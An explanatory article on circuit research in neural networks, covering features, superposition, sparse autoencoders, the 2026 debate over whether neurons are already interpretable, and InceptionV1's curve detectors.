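# Circuits in neural networks and what they show about learned abstractions

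## Neural networks and the idea of taking them apart

Circuit research studies artificial neural networks, the programs behind image recognition and chatbots. Engineers set up a training procedure instead of writing a network's rules by hand, and the procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are right. This produces a network that works without showing its makers how it works. Circuit researchers try to find out by taking the trained network apart. They look for internal variables that track something in the input, such as a curve or a dog's head, and then for the connections that build one such variable out of others. Their work is part of a wider field called mechanistic interpretability. A larger question behind it is whether separately trained networks, or even networks and brains, learn the same distinctions.

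### What a network computes

A network starts from a list of numbers. For a photograph, these are the amounts of red, green and blue at each pixel. The first layer turns the list into a new list, the second layer turns that into another, and the last layer produces the answer, for instance a score for each breed of dog. An artificial neuron is just one number in one of these lists. To compute it, the machine multiplies each number in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and, in a common design, replaces the total with zero if it is negative:

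a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the earlier numbers, the w's are the weights, b is the constant and a is the neuron's activation on this input. An earlier neuron excites the later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. The cut-off at zero is called ReLU, for "rectified linear unit". Without it or another nonlinear step, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

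Activations change with every input, while the weights stay put once training is over. Training usually begins with random weights. The network produces an output for an example, and a formula, the loss L, measures how wrong the output is. Calculus then gives, for each weight, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and the machine moves the weight a small step η downhill:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

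Gradient descent repeats this step over a great many examples, usually changing only the weights and not the wiring. In the 2021 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah, who led much of the early circuit work, compares neurons to the variables in a computer program and weights to its code. On this analogy, understanding the weights requires knowing what the neurons represent.

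Image networks such as InceptionV1, the classic subject of circuit research, rely on convolutions. A neuron in a convolutional layer takes its input from a small window, say five positions by five, and the same grid of weights applies wherever the window sits in the image. One "neuron" is therefore a detector copied across the whole image, and the connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights whose pattern can be meaningful.

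Language models mostly use the transformer design. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, the residual stream. Each layer has two kinds of part. Attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's. The MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") consists of ordinary neurons and works on each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write a layer as two additions, leaving out a rescaling step:

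h′ = h + Attention(h)
h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each part of the network adds to the residual stream without overwriting what is already there. At any depth, the stream equals the token's initial encoding plus everything that earlier parts have added, so a researcher can split it into separate contributions. A late layer can also directly use what an early layer added. However, the individual numbers in the stream have no special status, because one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the weights to match, and get the same outputs. A meaningful variable may therefore lie along any direction, meaning any weighted combination of the numbers.

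### Why behaviour does not settle the matter

A learned abstraction is an internal variable that responds to what many different inputs have in common and ignores the rest. For example, a neuron in InceptionV1 responds to a dog's head whether the dog faces left or right, although the two pictures may share almost no pixel values. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, found that the network detects the two cases separately and then merges them. They had half expected a cruder mechanism, in which the neuron ignores the head's direction by responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. The two mechanisms would respond in much the same way to ordinary photographs of dogs, where the parts are nearly always in their proper places.

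The problem is general, and a line of algebra shows why in the simplest networks. A network with two layers and no cut-off at zero has the output W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights. If we multiply W₁ by any invertible table A and W₂ by its inverse, the output W₂A⁻¹AW₁x is unchanged, but every activation in between may be different. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) follows such a network on a random walk through its possible weights, in which the hidden activations drift while the output stays constant. The solutions also differ in how well they withstand noise, so the choice among them matters even if they merely relabel the same variables.

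*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output at every pixel. One network came from Picbreeder, an experiment in open-ended evolution of images. Kumar and colleagues trained the other by gradient descent to draw the same skull, then displayed the activations of each hidden neuron in both networks as a picture. The evolved network came close to having one component for each regularity in the image, whereas the trained one had split the same regularities into redundant, entangled pieces. Because the two networks give the same output at every pixel, comparing their outputs would not reveal this difference. This is a toy example, since each network draws only one picture.

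Ordinary classifiers can behave almost alike while differing internally. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compares pairs of networks that had different training histories but shared a final phase of training. Average accuracy ended at 98.6 per cent for one group and 98.5 per cent for the other, but their internal representations still differed measurably. The paired networks also disagreed on 2.7 per cent of individual predictions.

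Planetary motion is a useful test because physicists know two good ways to predict it. Kepler fitted an ellipse to the orbit, while Newton computed the force on the planet at each instant and could derive the ellipse from it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted positions accurately, even for solar systems outside its training data. They then trained it a little further to output the force. The forces it predicted implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed from one slice of the data to another.

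Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the earlier team's choice to divide each coordinate into 7,000 separate bins, which meant the transformer began training with no information about which positions were close together. They used continuous coordinates instead, added noise during training, and varied how many past positions the transformer received. When it received two, they could recover the force from its activations almost perfectly (an R² of about 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit), but the dimensions of the ellipse less well, at about 0.9. When it received a hundred, the pattern reversed, and R² was about 0.998 for the ellipse and 0.9 for the force. The transformers that received more positions also predicted somewhat better, so the two kinds do not behave identically. Still, accurate predictions of the planet's next position do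 not by themselves show whether a transformer represents the ellipse or the force.

Behavioural tests are still useful. Vafa and colleagues' own test is behavioural, since it measures how a model behaves when it has to learn a new task from little data. Well-designed tests can also correct mistaken beliefs about how a network works internally. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture and colour in a controlled way and found that convolutional image networks rely mainly on local shape to recognise objects, rather than on texture, as many researchers had come to believe. Networks for medical images relied more on colour, and networks for satellite and aerial images more on texture. Such experiments narrow down which cue a network uses, but they do not show what the network computes from it.

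### The three claims of 2020

*Zoom In* proposed to look at the computation directly, one neuron and one weight at a time. It rested the proposal on three claims:

1. Features are the basic units of neural networks. A feature corresponds to a direction, a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer, and often to a single neuron.
2. Weights connect features into circuits. A circuit is a subgraph of the network: a set of features and the weighted connections between them.
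3. Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

Olah and colleagues included in their first two claims the idea that people can rigorously study and understand features and circuits. Researchers were far from agreeing on this. Some took the existence of meaningful neurons to be almost trivial, while others thought the reported cases were mistakes. *Zoom In* itself acknowledged that polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, were a serious obstacle. Olah and colleagues described their evidence for the third claim, which they named universality, as anecdotal.

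They called all three claims "deliberately speculative" and compared them to three claims the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Schwann held that the cell is the unit of structure, physiology and organisation in living things; that it exists both as a distinct entity and as a building block of organisms; and that cells form freely, much as crystals do. Biologists kept the first two claims but rejected the third after Robert Remak, Rudolf Virchow and others established in the 1850s that cells come from existing cells. Olah and colleagues concluded that a strong claim can be worth stating even if it turns out to be wrong.

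The comparison also fits how their claims depend on one another. Cell biology survived the loss of Schwann's third claim, and they expected circuit research to survive, in a reduced form, if their own third claim, universality, failed. They suggested that if every species had cells with entirely different organelles, biologists would study a few important species and give up on cells in general. If universality holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and use it on one network after another. If it mostly fails, researchers must start again with each network that matters and hope that it isn't replaced every year.

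The analogy with cells makes circuits seem better defined than they are. A circuit has no boundary like the membrane that a microscope shows around a cell, so researchers have to decide which weights are small enough to ignore. Even for their best-understood example, the neurons that detect curves, Olah and colleagues mention a long tail of smaller connections that they left out of their main account.

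### From InceptionV1 to language models

People looked inside networks long before 2020. Barez and colleagues begin their history in the 1960s, and note that by 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus had shown that the early layers of an image network detect edges and deeper layers detect more complex patterns. Olah spent four years at Google Brain building tools to visualise such features, then led the interpretability team at OpenAI. There the group settled on InceptionV1, which has around 10,000 neurons, few enough that a group could hope to study them one by one. Distill, an online journal Olah had helped found, published the results from March 2020 as a series of short articles, many on a single circuit or family of neurons. The work was slow, and in the 2021 interview Olah said the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, when the largest language models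 already had hundreds of billions.

By then Olah and several colleagues had left to start Anthropic, and they turned to language. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) started again with transformers of at most two layers. They left out MLP layers, on which they had made much less progress. Researchers later studied MLP layers and larger models with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. By mid-2024 they were applying them to models with billions of parameters. Anthropic then linked such features into graphs of how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at its answer to a single prompt. The method spread quickly, and in August 2025 researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published a joint review of it. In that review,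 Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath judged the existing tools, or "microscopes", imperfect but good enough to answer many important questions. Researchers who agree on methods still disagree about aims. Barez and colleagues describe some groups that want a complete causal account of a model and others that will accept whatever helps with a particular safety problem.

### Circuits, probes and attribution maps

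Readers often confuse circuit analysis with two other ways of explaining a network that are older or more widely used. Suppose a network has correctly labelled a photograph of a spaniel facing left.

An input-attribution map, or saliency map, marks the pixels that most affected the label. In a simple version, the computer works out how much the score for "spaniel" would change with a small change in each pixel, and colours the pixels accordingly. The snout and ears might light up. That locates the evidence in the picture and leaves open what the network did with it, since a detector of whole heads and a detector of jumbled parts could both produce this map. Barez and colleagues add that different attribution methods can explain the same prediction quite differently, and that some are insensitive to the network's weights, which is a bad sign in a method meant to explain the network. (The "attribution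 graphs" of recent circuit research are another matter: they trace contributions among features inside the model.)

Probing tests whether information can be decoded from a layer. For example, a researcher collects the layer's activations for many photographs of dogs, labels each photograph by whether the dog faces left or right, and trains a small separate classifier to predict the direction from the activations alone. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces the practice to studies from 2015 that tested numerical encodings of words for grammatical and semantic properties. In a well-known later study, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and decoded from its activations which pieces stood on which squares.

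A successful probe shows that a network contains some information, but not that the network uses it. Neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina", and *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) explains it. If each stage of processing receives its input only from the stage before, a powerful enough decoder can recover from an early stage anything that can be decoded from a later one. A powerful enough classifier could therefore identify objects from the activity of the retina, but that would not mean the retina recognises objects. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the general problem as a contrast between information and use. The same doubt applies to the planetary result. Liu and colleagues found forces and ellipses with linear probes, and each kind of transformer carried a fair amount of information about the other's quantity.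 Their probes do not show whether either kind computes the next position from the quantity it encodes best.

Circuit analysis is meant to supply the missing part by identifying which variables feed which others, through what weights, and with what effect on the output. Experiments can prove these claims wrong. If the account of the dog-head neuron is right, switching off the left-facing pathway should weaken the neuron's response to heads that face left, but not to heads that face right. Barez and colleagues accordingly ask that a mechanistic analysis deal with the model's internals and support its causal claims by intervening on them. A probe can become part of such an analysis. If a researcher pushes the activations along the direction the probe found and the output shifts as predicted, the model was using the information.

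Circuit analysis has a narrower scope than attribution maps or probes. An attribution map takes seconds to compute and works for any picture, and a probe can test for any property that someone has labeled. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that a circuit supports statements about a tiny part of the network, and they could only hope that enough such statements would add up to an account of the whole.

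## Features: what circuits are made of

A circuit is a kind of wiring diagram, and researchers call the things it connects "features". They use the word in three senses, often without saying which.

In the broadest sense, a feature is any scalar function of the input, that is, any rule that turns a picture or a text into one number. The glossary to Olah and colleagues' *Zoom In* defines the word this way. The brightness of the top-left pixel and the activation of any neuron are both features in this sense.

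A narrower sense limits features to directions in a layer. If the layer's neurons have activations a₁ to aₙ, a direction gives each of them a weight v, and the value of the feature is

v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + vₙaₙ

A single neuron is the special case of a direction in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. Directions matter because a neuron in the next layer starts by computing a weighted sum of activations, so it can respond to a direction in one step.

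Many researchers use "feature" even more narrowly, to mean a property that a person can state, such as "contains a floppy ear". Olah and colleagues call this a meaningful feature. It must respond to the property itself, even if noisily.

A layer of 500 neurons has infinitely many directions, and none of them is guaranteed to track something a person could put into words. Olah and colleagues claimed that features correspond to directions and that people can understand them, which assumed that people can describe the directions a network actually uses. Two cases in InceptionV1 cast doubt on that assumption, at least for single neurons.

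### A neuron for cats and cars

Neuron 4e:55, fairly late in InceptionV1, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Its activation is a scalar function of the image, and like every neuron, it is also a direction. The property it represents is hard to state because the accurate description is a list of these three things rather than a single property.

Olah and colleagues looked for a property shared by the items on the list. They used feature visualization, which repeatedly adjusts an image to raise a neuron's activation, so whatever appears in the image is there because it excites the neuron. For 4e:55, this produced a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. They concluded that the three had no subtle property in common and classed the neuron as polysemantic. In their glossary, the opposite is a pure feature, which responds to only one underlying variable.

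A neuron can respond to more than one case without being polysemantic. Olah and colleagues count the dog-head neuron as a legitimate feature, although it responds to both left-facing and right-facing dogs. Those cases belong together, while the cats and cars that activate a polysemantic neuron do not. That is partly a judgement about the world, so someone who found a link between cats and cars could overturn it without changing the network.

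Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to interpret. A weight between two neurons that each have one meaning represents a single relationship, such as wheels being evidence for cars. If each neuron has five meanings, the weight represents 25 possible relationships, and a researcher cannot consider any of them separately.

The other case is a car detector, a neuron in layer mixed4c that responds to wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top. It qualifies as a feature in all three senses. Olah and colleagues expected the next layer to contain a purer car detector, but the weights instead spread the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. On their reading, "car" was still a property a person can state and a direction in that layer, but no single neuron there represented it.

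They took this circuit as a clue to why polysemantic neurons exist. The network had a clean car neuron and then mixed its signal into other neurons, which suggested that mixing had some benefit and was not a failure to tell cars from dogs. They named the phenomenon superposition.

### How more features than neurons can fit

Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. The proposed benefit is that features can share neurons if they rarely occur together, which leaves other neurons free for more important uses.

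The geometry of spaces with many dimensions makes the idea plausible. When two directions are at right angles, activity along one doesn't affect a reading of the other. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions that are all at right angles to one another, but if a little overlap is acceptable, it has room for far more, and the number grows exponentially with n.

The overlap between two directions of length one is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. For two directions picked at random in n dimensions, the cosine averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√n. In 1,000 dimensions, that typical size is about 0.03, and only about one random pair in six billion has a cosine above 0.2 or below −0.2. Fifty thousand random directions make about 1.25 billion pairs, so probably none of those pairs would overlap by more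 than 0.2.

Overlap has a price, which is easiest to see in a space of two dimensions. Suppose that a network keeps three features in two numbers, along three directions spaced evenly around a circle:

A = (1, 0)
B = (−0.5, 0.87)
C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, a later neuron multiplies each of the two stored numbers by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the results. If only A is present, at strength 1, the stored numbers are (1, 0). The reading for A is 1, and the readings for B and C are both −0.5. These false readings are called interference. Setting negative readings to zero removes them, so the network recovers the original features exactly.

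If A and B are both present at strength 1, the stored numbers are (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for A and B are each 0.5, half the correct value. If all three features are present at strength 1, the stored numbers cancel to (0, 0) and every reading is zero. The scheme reads one feature at a time correctly, but its errors grow as more features appear together.

The same thing happens in 1,000 dimensions, but the effect is smaller. If k other features are active at strength 1 along random directions, the interference on any reading is typically about 0.03 × √k. Ten active features produce an error of about 0.1, a hundred produce 0.3, and a thousand produce an error as large as the signal. Superposition therefore requires features to be sparse, meaning that only a few of the many features are active on any one input. Cars and dogs seemed to fit this requirement, since few of the photographs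 InceptionV1 has to label contain both.

### How a sparse autoencoder is trained

If superposition is right, the variables to study are directions in activation space rather than individual neurons, and those directions are not known in advance. The most common way to search for them is with a sparse autoencoder. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) applied one to a one-layer transformer and extracted more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons.

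The procedure starts by running the original network on a large body of text and saving the activations of one layer, which form a list x of n numbers for each token. The autoencoder, a second and much simpler network, then learns from these lists while the original network stays unchanged.

Its first half, the encoder, turns x into a longer list f:

f = max(0, W_enc x + b_enc)

Each number in f is the activation of one candidate feature. There are m of them, with m usually many times larger than n. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original activations from f:

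x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a direction in the original layer. Together the columns form the dictionary, and the decoder rebuilds x as a weighted sum of them.

Training adjusts both halves by gradient descent to reduce a loss with two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The reconstruction term is the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The sparsity penalty charges for every active feature in proportion to its strength, and the constant λ sets the price. With no penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild x by switching on hundreds of features at once, which would be no easier to read than the neurons. Engineers also hold the length of each dictionary entry fixed, because otherwise training could dodge the penalty by making every f tiny and every entry huge. Many newer designs drop the penalty and simply keep the k largest features for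 each token. (A related device, the transcoder, learns to reproduce what a layer computes from its input, which makes it useful for tracing circuits.)

After training, researchers collect the passages of text that activate each feature most strongly and try to work out what the passages have in common. The loss does not measure meaning, so researchers have to test whether people can describe the directions that allow a sparse reconstruction. They also have to test separately whether the original network uses those directions.

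Bricken and colleagues found that a great many features could be described, and other researchers soon scaled the method up. Its weaknesses became clear at about the same time. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) pointed out that the reconstructions left out a lot. When researchers replaced a language model's residual stream at one layer with a reconstruction from one of the best autoencoders of the time, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying a circuit means inserting autoencoders at several layers, which may make the predictions even worse. Sparse autoencoders also did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for detecting and steering concepts in language models. *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of annotated rap lyrics on a Stanford website, uses that result as an insult.

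Another worry is that sparse autoencoders may produce plausible features where there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and then-standard statistical methods found "brain activity" that tracked the people's emotions. The paper notes that sparse autoencoders and several other interpretability methods can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Text has a lot of structure of its own, and a random layer may pass some of it on. An appealing list of features is therefore weak evidence of what a network learned in training, unless a researcher compares it with what the same method finds in an untrained network.

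### Why the dictionary is not unique

Suppose a network represents "blue" and "square" along two directions at right angles, and a blue square activates both at strength 1. An autoencoder could rebuild the activations with two dictionary entries, one for each property, at a penalty of 2λ, or with a single "blue square" entry that points halfway between them. The single entry needs a strength of √2 to reach the same point, so its penalty is only about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the loss is lower with the merged entry, even though the network computes with the two separate directions. Whether the merged entry appears depends on how many blue squares the data contain and how large the dictionary is.

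In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Patrick Leask and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes trained on the same model. They moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and checked how the reconstruction changed. Some features could replace ones the smaller dictionary already had. Others improved the reconstruction, which showed that the smaller dictionary was incomplete. They then trained another sparse autoencoder on the entries of a large dictionary and found that these were often not basic units, because many could be split into more general features. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

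The features a sparse autoencoder learns depend partly on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, had only 30 per cent of their features in common across seeds. Autoencoders trained with a sparsity penalty were more consistent across seeds than those that keep only the k largest features.

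Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, therefore describe such features as underdetermined when researchers treat them as mechanisms. They also cite evidence that the instability is limited, because separately trained autoencoders may learn different individual features that still occupy the same subspaces, or sets of several dimensions. The evidence rules out reading the dictionary as the network's own list of parts, but a researcher can still take one entry from it, push the model's activations along that entry and see a predictable change in the output.

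### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped introduce the idea of superposition, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it had been a mistake. The essay revisits the InceptionV1 examples he published with Olah in 2020. Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, presents the essay as a working hypothesis. Its central claim is that a network's own neurons are mostly legible, so researchers can study them without first training an autoencoder.

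Cammarata grants that InceptionV1's later layers looked messy, and he and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last one. He now blames faults in the architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and weak tools, which made the result look worse than it was. Engineers have since changed how they build networks to help deep layers learn. Cammarata trained a version of InceptionV1 with such changes, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

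Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition suggests that a network with too few neurons should use the same neuron for unrelated things. He reports that the small networks instead drew coarser distinctions. One neuron would respond to many kinds of car, while a larger network would have separate neurons for particular kinds. This is his best evidence against superposition in image networks, because it tests a point on which the two accounts make different predictions. The 99 to 100 per cent figure is less decisive because it comes from an altered network. It shows that a network of this size can be legible, but not that the original was.

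Cammarata reinterprets the two classic cases. The car circuit was the only example of its kind in *Zoom In*, and he writes that it was the only one he ever saw. Superposition requires some later neuron to recover the car signal from the pattern across the dog neurons, and he says that none does. To his knowledge, nobody has published another circuit with the right structure. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, he now explains the cat-and-car neuron by saying it responded to a V shape that cats and cars share. In 2020 he and his co-authors had explicitly ruled out a shared feature. The new explanation predicts that a V shape with no cat or car around it should activate the neuron.

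### Recursive generalization

Cammarata's alternative explanation for why a neuron might respond to things that look unrelated is recursive generalization. As training goes on, a neuron begins to detect things related to what it already detects, and then things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The first and last of these triggers look unrelated in the finished neuron, but following its development during training would show how one led to the other.

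A neuron can have several triggers under both accounts, so counting triggers can't show which account is right. The accounts differ on why particular triggers end up together. Under superposition, the grouping is close to arbitrary. Many other groupings would have worked nearly as well, and knowing one of a neuron's triggers barely helps predict the rest. Under recursive generalization, each new trigger is closely related to an earlier one, and a researcher should be able to find the links by saving copies of the network during training. Cammarata did this while retraining the original InceptionV1 design. He picked the neurons that were hardest to interpret and reports that they had expanded to respond to closely related features.

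His figures for language models are preliminary. In many current models, a neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, so he counts each sign, or "pole", separately. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

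Much of that gap must come from the measuring. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that seemed to have unrelated functions because the tool for describing neurons used only the preceding text, while the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to appear. He also acknowledges that the percentages depend on how weak an activation counts and on what counts as a single thing. For example, if a neuron responds to the same idiom in two languages, a strict judge will count two functions where a lenient one counts one. Loose enough standards would make almost any neuron count as clean, so the growth histories are better evidence than the percentages.

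### Evidence from language models

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero at every step, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. Most of a neuron's influence on the output came from its most extreme activations, roughly the top and bottom 3 per cent.

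This result bears on earlier reports of polysemantic neurons, because a neuron that seems to respond to everything may do so only at strengths that hardly affect the output. Tigges and colleagues sorted the strong activations by circuit, based on which earlier components had driven the neuron and which later ones used its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered overwhelmingly more than the others. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as one for Colorado that also has a rare role related to tornadoes.

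Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar view at Anthropic by looking at what neurons output. An MLP neuron can add only one fixed direction to the residual stream, scaled by its activation and reversed if the activation is negative. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the model towards the word "John" both in prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by its inputs, it looks as polysemantic as the cat-and-car neuron, and an automatic description of when it fires did not mention the name. In Shone and Dunlap's samples, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer.

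The example of John shows that a neuron can look like a jumble of unrelated things if we study only what triggers it. The example also fits only loosely with the idea of a feature as a property of the input that we can state. The hacker's tool and the evangelist have little in common except the word that comes next, so the best way to describe this neuron briefly is by its effect.

### The replies

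The essay drew a lot of attention. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire therefore has a financial stake in how people receive the claim, which is a reason to want independent tests.

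*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that other researchers were less enthusiastic. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch and said it made the underlying problems no easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings, and objected that the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field.

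Hilton's 0.01 per cent and Cammarata's 90 per cent can both be right, because Cammarata is counting neurons whose main function a person can describe, whereas Hilton is describing how well people understand the whole network. A person could know what every neuron responds to without knowing what thousands of them do together. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

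The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, put numbers on that difficulty. The Goodfire measurement of sparsity came from one model, so inneratom-ai repeated it on 23 open models, asking how many neurons each must keep per token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more of them in total:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
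|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, for instance, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. These counts do not measure whether each neuron is legible, and inneratom-ai has announced a separate study of the 90 per cent claim. But they show that even if every neuron had a perfect label, fully explaining how a mid-sized model processes one token could involve hundreds of thousands of labels.

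The same tests weakened the headline figure for Goodfire's own model. Tigges and colleagues had left alone one expert that is active for every token. When inneratom-ai counted it, the share of active neurons kept by their rule rose from 7.8 to about 18 per cent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which grouped similar tokens before they reached the neurons.

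Another problem is that an average over ordinary text gives little information about rare cases or situations unlike the training data. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that researchers took up this work partly to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in such situations. A role that a neuron plays once in ten million tokens would hardly affect the loss, but a safety researcher might still need to know about it.

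Superposition may still occur in the residual stream, which Cammarata's argument about neurons does not cover. Linda Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees that the neurons of a well-trained transformer probably do not hold features in superposition, but expects something like it in the residual stream. The stream carries the output of every layer, usually in several times fewer dimensions than a single MLP layer has neurons, so it has the greatest need for compression. Interference is a reason not to compress everywhere, because the errors would accumulate from layer to layer. Linsefors also cites a method that splits a model's weights into separate working parts, which found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

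The individual numbers in the residual stream have no special status, so they can't serve as features the way neurons might. Even if Cammarata is right about MLP layers, a researcher who wants to know what passes between them still has to choose directions in the stream, and sparse autoencoders trained on it will learn different sets of directions from one run to the next.

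## Circuits in vision networks

In the early layers of InceptionV1, many single neurons respond to something people can easily name, so researchers could study the connections between them without first searching for directions in activation space. The standard example is a family of ten neurons in layer mixed3b that detect curves. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) chose this family for *Curve Detectors* because it is only a few layers from the pixels and artificial curves are easy to draw. They expected the work to take a week, but it took months.

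Each of the ten neurons in InceptionV1 responds to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation. For example, one responds most to an arch shape and another to a bowl shape. The neurons formed while the network was learning to label photographs, without anyone designing them to detect curves.

### Reading an algorithm from the weights

InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors in stages. The first layers detect short edges, later layers join them into lines and small, rough curves, and the layer mixed3b combines those into full curve detectors. The connection from one early curve detector to one full detector is a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each position in the window.

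Olah and colleagues showed these grids as images. If the two detectors prefer the same orientation, the large positive weights trace the shape of the curve, and the surrounding weights are near zero or slightly negative. An early detector that fires (has an activation above zero) anywhere along the curve therefore excites the full detector. If the early detector prefers the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative.

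A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a neuron can respond only to a complete arch. Suppose a full arch detector has a weight of +1 from each of the early arch detectors at five positions along an arch, a weight of −1 from each of the early bowl detectors at the same positions, and a constant of −2. A complete arch activates all five early arch detectors, which gives the full detector an activation of 5 − 2 = 3. A fragment that covers two positions gives 2 − 2 = 0. A bowl that crosses the arch at two positions gives −2 − 2 = −4, which the cut-off turns into 0.

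The real weights have finer structure. When an early detector's orientation differs slightly from the full detector's, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve that the early detector fits better. The whole pattern also rotates with the full detector's preferred orientation, as expected if all ten neurons carry out the same algorithm at different angles.

The pictures are approximate. InceptionV1 makes this connection in two steps with a ReLU in between, but Olah and colleagues ignored the ReLU and multiplied the two sets of weights together.

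### Seven arguments that the neurons detect curves

A neuron that fires for pictures with curves might be responding to objects that often have curves, such as clocks or wheels, rather than to the curves themselves. Olah and colleagues offered seven arguments against this and other doubts, four about the neurons' responses to images and three about their connections.

When feature visualization builds images to excite neurons that seem to detect curves, the images reliably show curves, even when researchers explicitly push for variety. This rules out the possibility that curves merely accompany whatever really makes the neurons fire. However, the method finds only what excites a neuron most, and the neuron might respond weakly to something quite different.

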